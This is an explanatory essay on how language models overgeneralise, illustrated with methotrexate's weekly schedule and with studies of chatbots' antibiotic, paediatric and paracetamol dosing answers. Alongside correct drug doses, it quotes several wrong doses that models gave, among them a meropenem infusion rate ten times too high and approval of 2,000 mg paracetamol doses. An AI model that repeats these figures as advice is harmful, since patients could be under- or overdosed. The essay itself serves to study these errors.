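# Overgeneralisation in language models: when a learned pattern gives a wrong detail

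## What overgeneralisation is, with a worked example

A language model overgeneralises when it applies a common rule to a case where the rule does not hold. Most tablets are for daily use, so a model may answer "once a day" for a tablet that patients should take once a week. A reader has little reason to doubt this answer, because it is the right kind of answer and would be correct for most tablets. Overgeneralisation is one source of hallucinations, which is what researchers call a model's plausible but false or unsupported statements. Linguists described the same error in children long before language models existed.

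### How a language model produces an answer

In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of over 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) describe how a language model predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of some 30,000 to 250,000. For any opening, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can pick the most probable token each time or draw at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. During training, the model processes billions of tokens of real text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers so that its predictions fit that text better.

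None of these steps looks up a fact. The words "once a week" are probable after a question about a certain drug only because training made them so. Commercial chatbots are trained further after this stage, and some can search for documents, but they still write their answers by predicting words.

The model has to generalise because nearly every question is a new string of words. Chang and Bergen describe a hypothetical model that has only memorised its training text verbatim. It would perfectly predict any sentence it had seen, but its output for any other sentence would be random or otherwise useless. At the opposite extreme, a model might always produce "the", the most frequent token, or might look only at the previous word. Real models pass through these last two behaviours early in training. They end up somewhere between the extremes, and any given pattern can influence a prediction too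 little or too much.

Chang and Bergen add that a model often misapplies a broad rule because the narrower rule that would have corrected it is too weak. A model may give the same wrong answer, "daily" for a weekly drug, either because it produces "daily" too readily or because its link between that drug and "weekly" is too weak.

### Pattern, exception, condition, attribute

A *pattern* is a regularity in the training text that lets a model predict what comes next. An *exception* is a case that resembles the pattern but has a different correct answer. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022), a paper on how computers might handle general statements, gives the example of a person inferring from "birds can fly" that Polly the bird can fly, which is reasonable even for someone who knows that penguins can't. People rely on such rules because they rarely have complete information.

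The *condition* is the fact that determines whether the pattern applies. For Polly, it is her species. An *attribute* is a specific detail stated about something, such as a dose, an interval, a date, a name or a diagnosis. Overgeneralisation means giving the attribute that is right for the common case when a condition makes it wrong.

### The example of methotrexate

Methotrexate is used to treat autoimmune diseases and cancer. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2019) describes the dosing schedules for both. Patients with an autoimmune disease such as rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take a single low dose once a week, usually between 7.5 and 25 mg for arthritis. Cancer treatment schedules vary, and some include daily doses.

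The pattern is that patients take tablets every day, the exception is low-dose methotrexate, and the attribute is the interval between doses. The condition for the exception has two parts, the name of the drug and the disease. A question that names methotrexate but not the disease does not give enough information to determine the interval.

Now suppose that a model blends two predictions when someone asks how often an arthritis patient should take the drug. One prediction comes from tablets in general and puts 98% on "daily". The other comes from text about methotrexate itself and puts only 5% on "daily" and the remaining 95% on "weekly". Let the general pattern have a weight of 0.6 and the drug's own record a weight of 0.4. All these numbers are invented. The probability of "daily" is then

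0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.608

or about 61%, which leaves 39% for "weekly". A program that always takes the likelier answer will say "daily" every time, and one that draws at random will say it about six times in ten. The correct fact was in the mixture all along, and with 95% behind it, but the general pattern outweighed it.

The outcome depends heavily on the weights. "Daily" stays ahead until the weight on the general pattern drops below about 0.48. At a weight of 0.1, "daily" has a share of only 14%.

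This illustration does not describe a real network, but Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how a real one combines such contributions. In *Summing Up the Facts*, they examined a model with 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as it completed sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some components responded to the Colosseum and raised the scores of facts about it, including Rome and Italy. Others responded to "in the country of" and raised the scores of many countries, more or less regardless of the landmark. Italy scored highest because both groups raised its score. The components tied to the subject could also raise the score of a wrong answer. For example, one raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the sentence needed his country.

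In that model, at least, a contribution from the general form of a question adds to a contribution from its particular subject. But this resembles the toy mixture only loosely, because the network adds scores before converting them into probabilities, whereas the toy averages the probabilities themselves. (Adding the log-odds with the same invented weights would give about 76% for "daily" instead of 61%.) Chughtai and colleagues also kept only sentences for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens, so they explain how recall succeeds but not how often a general contribution outweighs a specific one. They also found preliminary signs that the general components depend more on the subject in larger models.

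### A famous exception

People take methotrexate daily by mistake too. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 785 European reports of medication errors with the drug from January 2013 to March 2018. It found 146 cases of daily instead of weekly use, and 29 of those patients died. Some of the causes look much like a pattern applied too widely. Doctors on surgical and geriatric wards, who were not used to weekly dosing, prescribed the wrong schedule. In another kind of error, staff read a prescription marked only "M" as "morning" when it meant "Monday". Other causes, such as confusion between two similar-looking tablets or a patient's failing memory, are unrelated to patterns, so not all 146 cases can be counted as human overgeneralisation.

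*Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* (Abouzahir, Belhouss and Benyaich, 2024) describes a woman in her forties whose treatment was meant to be 15 mg of methotrexate per week. A nursing facility injected 15 mg per day without checking the prescription. She fell ill after the third injection and died some weeks later.

Deaths like hers have made the weekly schedule one of the most widely publicised exceptions in medicine. MacKenna, Curtis and colleagues (2020) report in *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* that the British health service held an inquiry in 2000 after a patient's death, and that a national safety alert followed in 2006. The government's safety notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* includes the dosing interval in its title.

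Models train on text like this, so a good model's success on questions about the drug is not very surprising. In *Assessing the accuracy and completeness of artificial intelligence language models*, Coşkun, Yağız and colleagues (2024) put 23 questions about methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis to four chatbots, and two reviewers graded the replies. GPT-4 answered all 23 completely correctly, GPT-3.5 87%, and Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing 61% each. The study compares answers on mechanism of action, side effects and lifestyle, so a perfect score shows sound general knowledge of the drug more than it tests the dosing interval. Still, a strong model probably won't make the mistake in the textbook example, and these models were already old by 2024's standards.

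The likely reason is that a well-documented exception becomes a pattern itself. If "methotrexate" and "once weekly" appear together often enough in the training text, the model can predict the second from the first, just as it predicts "daily" for other tablets. In the toy mixture, this moves weight from the general pattern to the drug's own record. The risk should then be greater for exceptions that few texts state, or that depend on a fact about the patient rather than the name of the drug. Kidney function is one such fact, and researchers have measured how often models get antibiotic doses wrong for patients with poor kidney function.

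### From "goed" to language models

Children learning English go through a phase of saying "goed", although many of them said "went" before. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), summarise the observations in three stages. At first, a child uses a few very common past-tense forms, mostly irregular, and gets them right. Then the child learns many regular verbs, starts adding "-ed" even to invented words, and produces "goed" or even "wented". Later, the correct irregular forms return, and the child uses them alongside the rule. The change is gradual, and for a while a child may use right and wrong forms in the same conversation.

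Many linguists took this as evidence that the child had acquired an explicit, if unconscious, rule. Rumelhart and McClelland built a small network to show that no such rule was necessary. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's root and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with adjustable connections between them. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. Then they added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. From about round 11 to round 30, the network favoured forms like "gived" over "gave" for the common irregular verbs it had handled well before. After that it favoured the correct forms again, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

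The demonstration started a long dispute. The linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued in reply in 1988 that the network's systematic errors showed that a single mechanism could not cover both regular and irregular verbs. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) calls the network's success "modest", at about 67% on stems. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, but they thought the network's core ideas had spread widely through the study of language.

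The training schedule may have produced the dip in the 1986 result, because the dip began in the same round in which many regular verbs were added. Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that their schedule exaggerated how abruptly a child's vocabulary changes. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, avoided this problem by keeping the share of exceptions constant. He trained small networks to reproduce a smooth curve with one stretch shifted upwards by 0.8. The shifted stretch was the exception, and it supplied about 15% of the examples throughout training.

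The dip appeared anyway. The networks' predictions on the shifted stretch rose to about 0.65 above the ordinary curve, fell back to 0.43, and then climbed towards the correct 0.8. While they fell, accuracy on the ordinary stretches kept improving. The fall was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the examples and almost vanished at 40%, which fits the idea that networks learn a frequent exception as a pattern. Rarity does not fully explain the fall, since one of the four curves that Sabatelli tried showed practically none. These are also tiny networks fitting curves, so evidence about facts in language models has to come from other training experiments, in which researchers control how often each fact appears in the training data.

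Language models do learn many exceptions from ordinary text. English speakers can turn most sentences with an object into the passive, but they reject "Five days was lasted by the vacation". *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023) reports that a model's judgements on such sentences largely agreed with people's. The same paper notes that models sometimes translate "kick the bucket" word for word.

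Chang and Bergen applied the old idea to language models as a whole. They argue that many of the weaknesses in their survey are cases of over- or under-generalisation of patterns in text. A model that fails to recall a fact often falls back on a crude heuristic, such as choosing a word close in meaning to the words of the question. A model that recalls the fact for one phrasing but not when the punctuation changes has undergeneralised. This framing is useful but very broad, because almost any mistake can count as too much of one pattern or too little of another. We need a narrower definition to say something definite about a particular error.

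### Errors that look similar

*Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of research on AI and medicines, cites a study of AI-written hospital discharge summaries, 18% of which had potentially harmful safety problems. The problem was hallucinated information in 6% of the summaries, and 3% introduced medicines that nobody had prescribed. An added medicine may come from a learned pattern. For example, doctors usually recommend folic acid alongside low-dose methotrexate, so a model may add folic acid to the summary of a patient who takes methotrexate but was never prescribed folic acid. Nobody can tell from one summary whether the model followed such a pattern or added the medicine with no basis at all.

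Outdated knowledge is a different fault, in which the answer was right when the training text appeared but a guideline has since changed. Usen and Kuculmez (2025), in *Evaluation of the Performance of Large Language Models*, list hallucinated content and dependence on potentially outdated training data as separate limits of these systems. Newer text would correct an outdated answer, whereas an overgeneralised answer was wrong for the case from the start.

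Arithmetic errors are also different from overgeneralisation. A weekly dose of 15 mg is six 2.5 mg tablets, and a model that answers five has applied the right rule but miscalculated. Chang and Bergen, writing about models up to early 2023, suspected that weak arithmetic came from memorising many individual sums with little generalisation, which is close to the opposite of applying a rule too widely.

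### A test in three parts

An error counts as overgeneralisation when three things are true:

1. The model gets the common case right. Asked how often to take an ordinary once-daily tablet, it says "once a day".
2. Its wrong answer is the common case's answer. For low-dose methotrexate in arthritis it also says "once a day", and not "every two hours" or "once a month".
3. Changing the condition fails to change the answer. Two questions that are identical except for the name of the drug get the same interval.

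If the model gets the common case wrong, we have no evidence that it has learned the pattern, and it may just be bad at dosing. Checking that the wrong answer matches the common one rules out most random errors. This check works better for attributes with many possible wrong values, such as a dose in milligrams, than for those with only a few plausible values, such as a dosing interval, where a guess will often be "daily".

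The requirement about changing the condition matters even when a model has failed to tell two drugs apart by saying "once a day" for both. The two questions may also differ in other ways, such as length, wording or the patient's age, and any of these might have affected the answer. Paired cases remove that doubt because they differ only in the deciding condition. It also helps to ask each question several times, since many systems generate their words partly at random.

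A study that reports only the percentage of wrong answers cannot meet this test, because the test also depends on what those answers were. Even a full pass is evidence only about a model's behaviour. A model whose knowledge of methotrexate is outweighed by the general pattern, as in the toy mixture, would answer "daily" and pass, and so would a model whose training data never mentioned the drug.

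## Antibiotic doses for patients with kidney failure

Healthy kidneys remove many antibiotics from the blood, so patients whose kidneys have failed usually need smaller doses. Continuous dialysis, which filters the blood around the clock, also removes these drugs, so a patient receiving it may need a higher dose again. A model can therefore err by recommending the usual dose when a patient needs less, or by reducing the dose when dialysis makes the reduction unnecessary. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports what six AI systems recommended for three patients with failing kidneys.

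### How kidney failure and dialysis change a dose

*Clearance* is the volume of blood that the body clears of a drug in an hour. During a steady infusion, the concentration in the blood settles at the infusion rate divided by the clearance. An infusion of 10 mg an hour with a clearance of 5 litres an hour gives 2 mg per litre. If kidney failure lowers the clearance to 1 litre an hour, the same infusion gives 10 mg per litre.

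A drug's total clearance during dialysis is the sum of clearance by the kidneys, the rest of the body and the dialysis filter. In *How to use meropenem in pediatric patients undergoing CKRT?*, Butragueño-Laiseca, Troconiz and colleagues (2024) estimated each part for meropenem, an antibiotic for severe infections, using data from 16 critically ill children, seven of them on continuous dialysis. Healthy, mature kidneys would clear 5.5 litres an hour, but the kidneys of dialysed children who still produced urine cleared only 0.96. The rest of the body cleared 0.91 litres an hour and a medium-sized filter cleared 1.26. A child with no kidney function would therefore have a clearance of about 0.9 litres an hour without dialysis and 2.2 with it.

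The hospital in that study gave children 40 mg/kg every 8 hours. For those on dialysis, staff followed the recommended adjustment for kidney failure and lengthened the interval to 12 hours from the fourth dose. In the study's simulations, the longer interval left children under 30 kg with too little drug. The overgeneralised rule here was "give less in kidney failure", which is itself a well-known exception to the usual dose.

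According to UNMC's *Renal Dose Adjustment Guidelines for Antimicrobials* (2023), the filter removes small molecules more easily and removes more of a drug when the dialysis fluid flows faster, but drugs that bind to blood proteins mostly stay behind. Cefepime, another common antibiotic, is a small molecule, and only about 20% of it binds to proteins. In *Monte Carlo simulations of cefepime in children receiving continuous kidney replacement therapy* (Hambrick, Punt and colleagues, 2024), the filter accounted for about 25% to 63% of total clearance, with the highest share in simulated patients who had a fast flow and almost no kidney function of their own.

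The dose also depends on the kind of dialysis. Children's of Alabama's *Antimicrobial Dosing Recommendations in Patients on Renal Replacement Therapy* lists 50 mg/kg of cefepime every 12 hours during continuous dialysis, with a maximum of 2,000 mg per dose. For haemodialysis, which runs in sessions of a few hours, it lists 50 mg/kg every 24 hours, with a maximum of 1,000 mg per dose. Confusing the two would change the daily dose fourfold for a patient large enough to reach both maximums. Too little antibiotic can let the infection continue, and too much cefepime can harm the nervous system.

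### Three patients and six systems

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues wrote three short case descriptions, or vignettes:

- A 25-year-old woman weighing 60 kg has sudden kidney failure and has produced no urine for 24 hours. She is not on dialysis and needs cefepime.
- An 11-year-old boy weighing 35 kg also produces no urine. He is on continuous dialysis after a bone marrow transplant and needs cefepime.
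- A two-year-old girl weighing 10 kg has kidney and liver failure and needs meropenem. Her dialysis runs at a very high flow to remove ammonia, but she still produces urine.

Each question included a target based on the minimum inhibitory concentration, the lowest concentration of a drug that stops a bacterium from growing. The dose had to keep the drug above this concentration all the time, and the investigators also asked about keeping it above four times that concentration. For the girl, they told the systems to use a published pharmacokinetic model, a set of equations for how the body distributes and removes a drug. They then asked each system to explain its answer.

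The woman's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that kidneys remove, had doubled in a day to 3.0 mg/dL. Common formulas for kidney function assume that this level is steady. The Cockcroft-Gault formula would estimate her filtration at about 27 mL a minute, but a patient who has produced no urine for a day has almost no filtration. A system that applied the formula would overestimate how fast she clears cefepime.

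The six investigators included kidney specialists, pharmacologists and pharmacists. They used the research literature and their own experience to agree on suitable doses before they asked any system. Between 22 July and 30 September 2025, each of them put all three cases to ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, OpenEvidence and Perplexity. This produced 18 first answers per system, or 108 in all.

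The investigators used the free versions, except that two had institutional access to Copilot. ChatGPT ran on GPT-5 and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The paper lists Claude's version as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4", which seems to combine two names. The models behind Copilot and OpenEvidence, a clinicians' service trained on medical literature, were undisclosed. The systems were about a year old when the study came out in October 2026.

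The investigators counted an answer as concordant if its dose, interval and infusion time all matched their recommendation, partly concordant if only the total daily dose matched, and discordant if the daily dose differed. They scored only the first reply and only the maintenance dose, leaving out any larger starting dose. They also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use.

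To measure repeatability, each investigator gave one system the three cases three times, using a new browser session each time. The table gives the main results. The maximum in the "identical pairs" column is 3, which means that all three runs agreed.

| System | Match with literature | Match with Lexicomp | Identical pairs, mean | Variation in daily dose, mean | Answers with equations | Answers admitting uncertainty |
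|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 2.25 | 50% | 0 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 1.5 | 126% | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 0.25 | 108% | 10 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 1.5 | 263% | 0 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 41.7% | 0.5 | 469% | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 248% | 11 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

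The mean match with the literature was 63%. The variation figures give the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest. ChatGPT's 469% means that its highest dose for the same question was, on average, nearly six times its lowest. The largest variation was 1,000%, meaning the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. These figures are rough because only one person repeated the questions with each system.

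ChatGPT and Gemini wrote out equations most often and matched the literature least. OpenEvidence never used an equation and matched it best. It cited real and relevant sources in every answer, so it may have done well by finding a published dose instead of calculating one. But Perplexity's sources were also all real and relevant, and its match was only 69.3%, so a real citation did not guarantee the right dose. The investigators could check only three of Gemini's sources, and one of them did not exist.

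All of Claude's answers acknowledged uncertainty and none of ChatGPT's did, but Claude's doses were not reliably better. Of all the answers, 98% recommended measuring the drug level in the patient's blood. A clinician who followed that advice could catch some of the wrong doses.

### What counts as the right dose

Claude's answers scored 69.3% against the investigators' reading of the literature, tying for second place. The same answers scored 27.7% against Lexicomp, placing fifth of six. Copilot's score was the same under both standards. Measured accuracy on this task therefore depends heavily on which source defines the correct doses.

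Experts have disagreed about these doses for years. In *Antimicrobial Doses in Continuous Renal Replacement Therapy*, Kempke, Leino and colleagues (2016) applied three published dosing equations to a model patient and found that the calculated doses differed from those in a common dosing text by an average of 30% or more. *Exploring determinants in deciding the optimal antimicrobial dose in patients undergoing CRRT* reports that clinicians' knowledge and practice vary substantially and that the sources they consult give inconsistent advice.

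Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between patients. *A multicenter study on the effect of continuous hemodiafiltration intensity* found that prescribed dialysis intensity did not adequately predict how fast patients cleared antibiotics. A commentary, *Recommendation of Antimicrobial Dosing Optimization During Continuous Renal Replacement Therapy*, cites a study in which concentrations of drugs in this family varied up to a hundredfold between intensive-care patients.

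Disagreement among experts cannot excuse a system that gives the same patient two doses differing several-fold on the same day. But it makes the concordance scores hard to interpret, because an answer outside the investigators' range might still be defensible. A missing answer also counted as discordant, so declining to give a dose, as Claude sometimes did in the repeated runs, lowered the score as much as giving a dangerous one.

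The study had no human comparison group either. Hambrick and colleagues asked whether the systems could approximate a careful answer from a team of specialists, a higher standard than one doctor's answer at the bedside. They call their work a descriptive case series and did no formal statistical tests because three vignettes are too few.

### The meropenem dose for a 10 kg child

One of Claude's answers about the two-year-old girl combined a correct calculation with a wrong dose. The question gave the flow of dialysis fluid as 8,000 mL an hour per 1.73 m² of body surface, a conventional adult size, and the girl's surface as 0.3 m². Claude scaled the flow correctly:

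8,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 1,390 mL an hour

It then used standard equations and a published meropenem model to estimate her clearance and the drug's half-life. It recommended a continuous infusion of 320 to 400 mg a day but didn't explain how it had chosen that dose. For a 10 kg child, that is 32 to 40 mg/kg a day. The investigators' consensus was 80 to 120 mg/kg, or 800 to 1,200 mg a day, so Claude's dose was at most half of their minimum.

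Claude also misstated the hourly rate. A dose of 320 to 400 mg over 24 hours is 13 to 17 mg an hour, or 1.3 to 1.7 mg/kg an hour at the girl's weight. Claude wrote 13 to 17 mg/kg an hour, which is ten times too high, probably because it divided by 24 but not by her weight. A nurse who set the pump by that rate would give her between 3,100 and 4,100 mg a day, at least two and a half times the top of the consensus range, while a nurse who followed the daily total would give her too little.

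The hourly rate is an arithmetic error, but the daily dose is harder to judge. Butragueño-Laiseca and colleagues estimate a dialysed child's clearance at 0.96 litres an hour through the kidneys and 0.91 by other routes. If the filter clears the whole flow of 1.39 litres an hour, total clearance is 3.26 litres an hour. As a rough estimate, Claude's infusion would then give a concentration of about 4 to 5 mg per litre, and the consensus dose about 10 to 15. The girl's bacterium had a minimum inhibitory concentration of 2 mg per litre, so Claude's dose would meet the basic target but miss the stricter one of 8 mg per litre.

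The girl had a small filter. The same study estimated a clearance of only about 0.34 litres an hour for that filter, though at lower flows than hers. At that clearance, Claude's dose would give 6 to 7.5 mg per litre, still below 8.

Claude's infusion would meet both targets under an earlier published model by Thy and colleagues. Butragueño-Laiseca and colleagues report that this model estimates a total clearance of only 1.34 litres an hour for a 10 kg child with a dialysis flow slightly below the girl's. At that clearance, the infusion would produce a concentration of 10 to 12 mg per litre. The low estimate allows for almost no clearance by the child's own kidneys, which were still producing urine, so the consensus dose is probably the safer choice. But the investigators had asked for a dose from "a published population pharmacokinetic model", and the choice of model can change the result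 by more than a factor of two.

Several mistakes could have produced 32 to 40 mg/kg a day. Claude might have applied the usual reduction for kidney failure, or ignored the girl's remaining kidney function. It might also have mistaken a single dose (ordinarily 20 to 40 mg/kg, given every 8 hours) for the daily total. Only some of these mistakes would be overgeneralisation, and one wrong number is not enough to determine which one Claude made.

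### A full dose without working kidneys

Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who produced no urine. Of the errors that Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues describe, this one looks most like overgeneralisation, because adults with healthy kidneys and a severe infection often receive that much (2,000 mg every 8 or 12 hours). The investigators warn that the dose could be toxic for someone who cannot excrete the drug.

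A full dose in kidney failure is not always a mistake. De Waele and Carlier (2014), in *Beta-lactam antibiotic dosing during continuous renal replacement therapy*, discuss leaving doses unadjusted for the first one or two days of treatment. But this applies to patients on continuous dialysis, where the filter removes some of the drug. Two answers are also too few to establish a pattern, and most of Copilot's doses matched the literature.

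### Pattern matching or pharmacokinetics

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues attribute these failures to language models matching patterns in their training text instead of applying pharmacokinetics, and they call the variation between runs "a predictable consequence of model design". They are right that the models write by predicting tokens, but the models could still calculate, because the most probable next token may well be the correct result of a calculation.

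Their own data contain evidence on both sides. The systems used pharmacokinetic equations in 42 of the 108 cases, and the equations were appropriate in 40 of those. But that count includes equations that a system gave only when asked to explain a dose it had already given. Such equations may justify a number that came from somewhere else. Claude's meropenem answer showed no connection between the equations and the dose.

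Later work suggests that language models can get better at calculation. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env (2025)* describes a collection of more than 700 kinds of medical calculation and a training environment for them. After training, a model chose formulas more accurately and handled numbers better. Developers can also leave the calculation to other software. In *APOD (2026)*, a language model proposes pharmacokinetic equations and a separate program fits them to patients' data, which the language model never sees.

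The claim about pattern matching is also too broad to identify overgeneralisation, because a model could match patterns and still pick the right one, such as a published dose for children on continuous dialysis. To show that a system had applied the wrong pattern, the investigators would have needed paired cases, such as the same girl with and without dialysis. They nearly did this when they asked how the girl's dose should change if she stopped producing urine. But they asked this in the same conversation, with wording that implied an adjustment was needed, and they scored only the first reply for concordance.

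The variation between runs is evidence against a single stable pattern. If a system always fell back on the usual dose, it would give the same wrong answer each time, but Claude's three runs almost never agreed, and ChatGPT's doses differed several-fold. A system that picks words at random could switch between two competing patterns, as in the toy mixture for methotrexate. Its answers would then cluster around two doses, but we can't tell from percentages of variation whether they did.

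Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) found much steadier results in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*. In October 2024, they asked four chatbots about the medicines of 100 real geriatric patients. They asked each question in English and German and repeated it eight days later, for a total of 1,600 answers. The average quality scores hardly changed between the two dates, though averages can hide changes in individual answers. Gemini's score for correct dose recommendations did change significantly in one group of patients.

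Quality generally fell as kidney function got worse, with a few exceptions between neighbouring groups. Overgeneralisation would produce this trend, because "no adjustment needed" is often right for patients with good kidney function. A chatbot that always gave that answer would do well with those patients and badly with the others. Barbonus and colleagues suggest other causes, including the greater complexity of patients with poor kidney function and their scarcity in training data. Only eight of the 100 patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had complete kidney failure, so the trend provides little evidence about dialysis.

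Some newer models do take dialysis into account. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find missing medicines in 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease. Twenty of these patients had very poor kidney function and were not taking a certain class of kidney-protecting drug. Guidelines do not say whether to start it at that stage. GPT-5.4 recommended the class for all 11 patients who were not on dialysis and for none of the nine who were. This looks like a consistent policy, but the patients also differed in other ways, so the study was not a paired test.

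In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of multiple-choice questions about drug safety, not on free-form doses. They took rules from sources such as American guidance on medicines for older people. The two questions in each pair differed in one deciding fact, such as kidney function, age or pregnancy, so that a rule applied in one case but not the other. Each model saw the two questions separately.

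On average, the 28 models got both questions right in only 20% of the 89 pairs. GPT-5, which also powered ChatGPT in the antibiotic study, did so in 38.2%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 48.3%. A model had to choose exactly the right set of options, so in some of the pairs it failed, it may have reacted to the changed fact but still got an option wrong.

Of the 28 models, 25 did worse when the changed fact should have removed a warning than when it should have triggered one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, was right 62% of the time when a warning newly applied and 35.3% of the time when it no longer did. The models' written reasons often mentioned the changed fact, but their final answers kept the old warning. These errors would deny patients a suitable drug, not give them too much of one.

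## Children's doses, repeat doses and HIV medicines

Many facts besides kidney function can change how a patient should take a medicine, including a child's weight, an allergy, a recent meal or the time since the last dose. A model that gets such a case wrong may have overgeneralised, but it may also have miscalculated or never learned the rule. Researchers can partly separate these causes. If the question states the rule and the answer is still wrong, missing knowledge is probably not the cause. If the question leaves only a sum to do, the error is probably arithmetic.

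### Doses by body weight

Doctors prescribe many children's medicines in milligrams per kilogram, and a nurse has to work out how much liquid to draw from the bottle. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine such calculations to three models and to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards. In one calculation, a child weighing 10 kg needs 10 mg/kg of dipyrone, a painkiller, and the bottle contains 1.25 g in every 5 ml. The dose is 100 mg and each millilitre holds 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 ml.

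ChatGPT-4o and Claude (the paper gives its version as both 3.0 and 3.5) answered all nine questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, answered six correctly. The nurses averaged 93%, and only 83% of them correctly answered the question they found hardest. The models were also far faster, but the nurses' average time of 27 minutes has a standard deviation of more than two hours, so it probably includes time when some had left the online survey open.

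These questions give a model little opportunity to overgeneralise. The published examples state the dose, so a model could give the adult dose only by ignoring a number in the question. Levin and colleagues call all of Llama's mistakes "reduction errors", presumably because the doses were too low, whereas an adult dose would usually be too high for a child. Llama more likely made arithmetic errors, which the two larger models did not make on these calculations.

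A model is more likely to leave out weight-based dosing when the prompt doesn't mention it. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way for hospitals to review failures of clinical AI, uses the example of a four-year-old boy with an ear infection. The prompt gave his weight as 17 kg, and Claude Opus 4.7 recommended amoxicillin "at standard dosing" for ten days. A suitable answer would have specified 80–90 mg/kg a day, or about 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day for this boy.

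The model never named a dose, so it is unclear whether it applied the adult rule to a child. "Standard dosing" for a four-year-old could also mean the standard dose per kilogram. Even a number might not have settled this, because a common adult dose of amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day, totals 1,500 mg a day, which is within this boy's range. The answer was too vague to use safely, which is a different fault from a wrong attribute.

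### Another dose of a painkiller

People can buy paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen without a prescription, and they often ask online whether they can take more. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoseBench, a test made up of 230 such questions about adults. The researchers took 145 questions from Reddit, adapted 77 from existing medical datasets and wrote the other eight. Two people labelled each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" according to American product labels. They agreed on 222 and then resolved the rest.

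A repeat dose has to meet the limits on dose size, timing and daily total. The label of Extra Strength Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, allows two 500 mg caplets every six hours and no more than six caplets in 24 hours. Someone who takes two caplets at 6 am, noon and 6 pm has reached the daily limit, so two more at midnight would exceed it even though six hours have passed. This product's limit is 3,000 mg a day, lower than the familiar general limit of 4,000 mg for paracetamol. A model that has learned only the general limit would wrongly approve a seventh caplet.

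In the study's clearest case of a misapplied rule, a Reddit user asked GPT-4o-mini whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The model approved this because the total stayed within 4,000 mg a day, but each dose was twice the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because when another user asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, the same model refused and gave 1,000 mg as the typical maximum. It reported a confidence of 9 out of 10 both times.

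The daily limit is usually a sensible check, because most people take paracetamol in doses of 500 or 1,000 mg. Here it gave the wrong answer because of the size of each dose, so the error looks like overgeneralisation. But the two Reddit questions are not paired cases, because they differ in wording and only one mentions a daily total, which may have steered the model towards the daily limit. A proper pair would keep the total at 4,000 mg and compare 2,000 mg twice a day with 1,000 mg four times a day.

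Kousar and colleagues put every question to eight models five times and used the most common answer as each model's result. They repeated the test twice, first with a sheet of dosing rules in the prompt and then with a one-sentence checklist instead. The checklist was an instruction to check the strength, earlier doses, elapsed time, 24-hour total and any missing information, but contained no facts about the drugs. The table shows how often each model approved one of the 114 prohibited doses.

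| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Prohibited doses approved, plain question | Approved with dosing rules | Approved with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 14.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 48.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 40.4% | 46.5% |
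| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 5.3% |

Accuracy was poor throughout, given that always answering "no" would score 49.6%. The dosing rules raised the accuracy of all eight models, but wrong approvals fell in only three, rose slightly in three and stayed the same in two. Most of these approvals therefore can't have come from simply not knowing the rules, unless the sheet didn't cover those questions. That remains possible in some cases, because Kousar and colleagues used one fixed sheet for everything.

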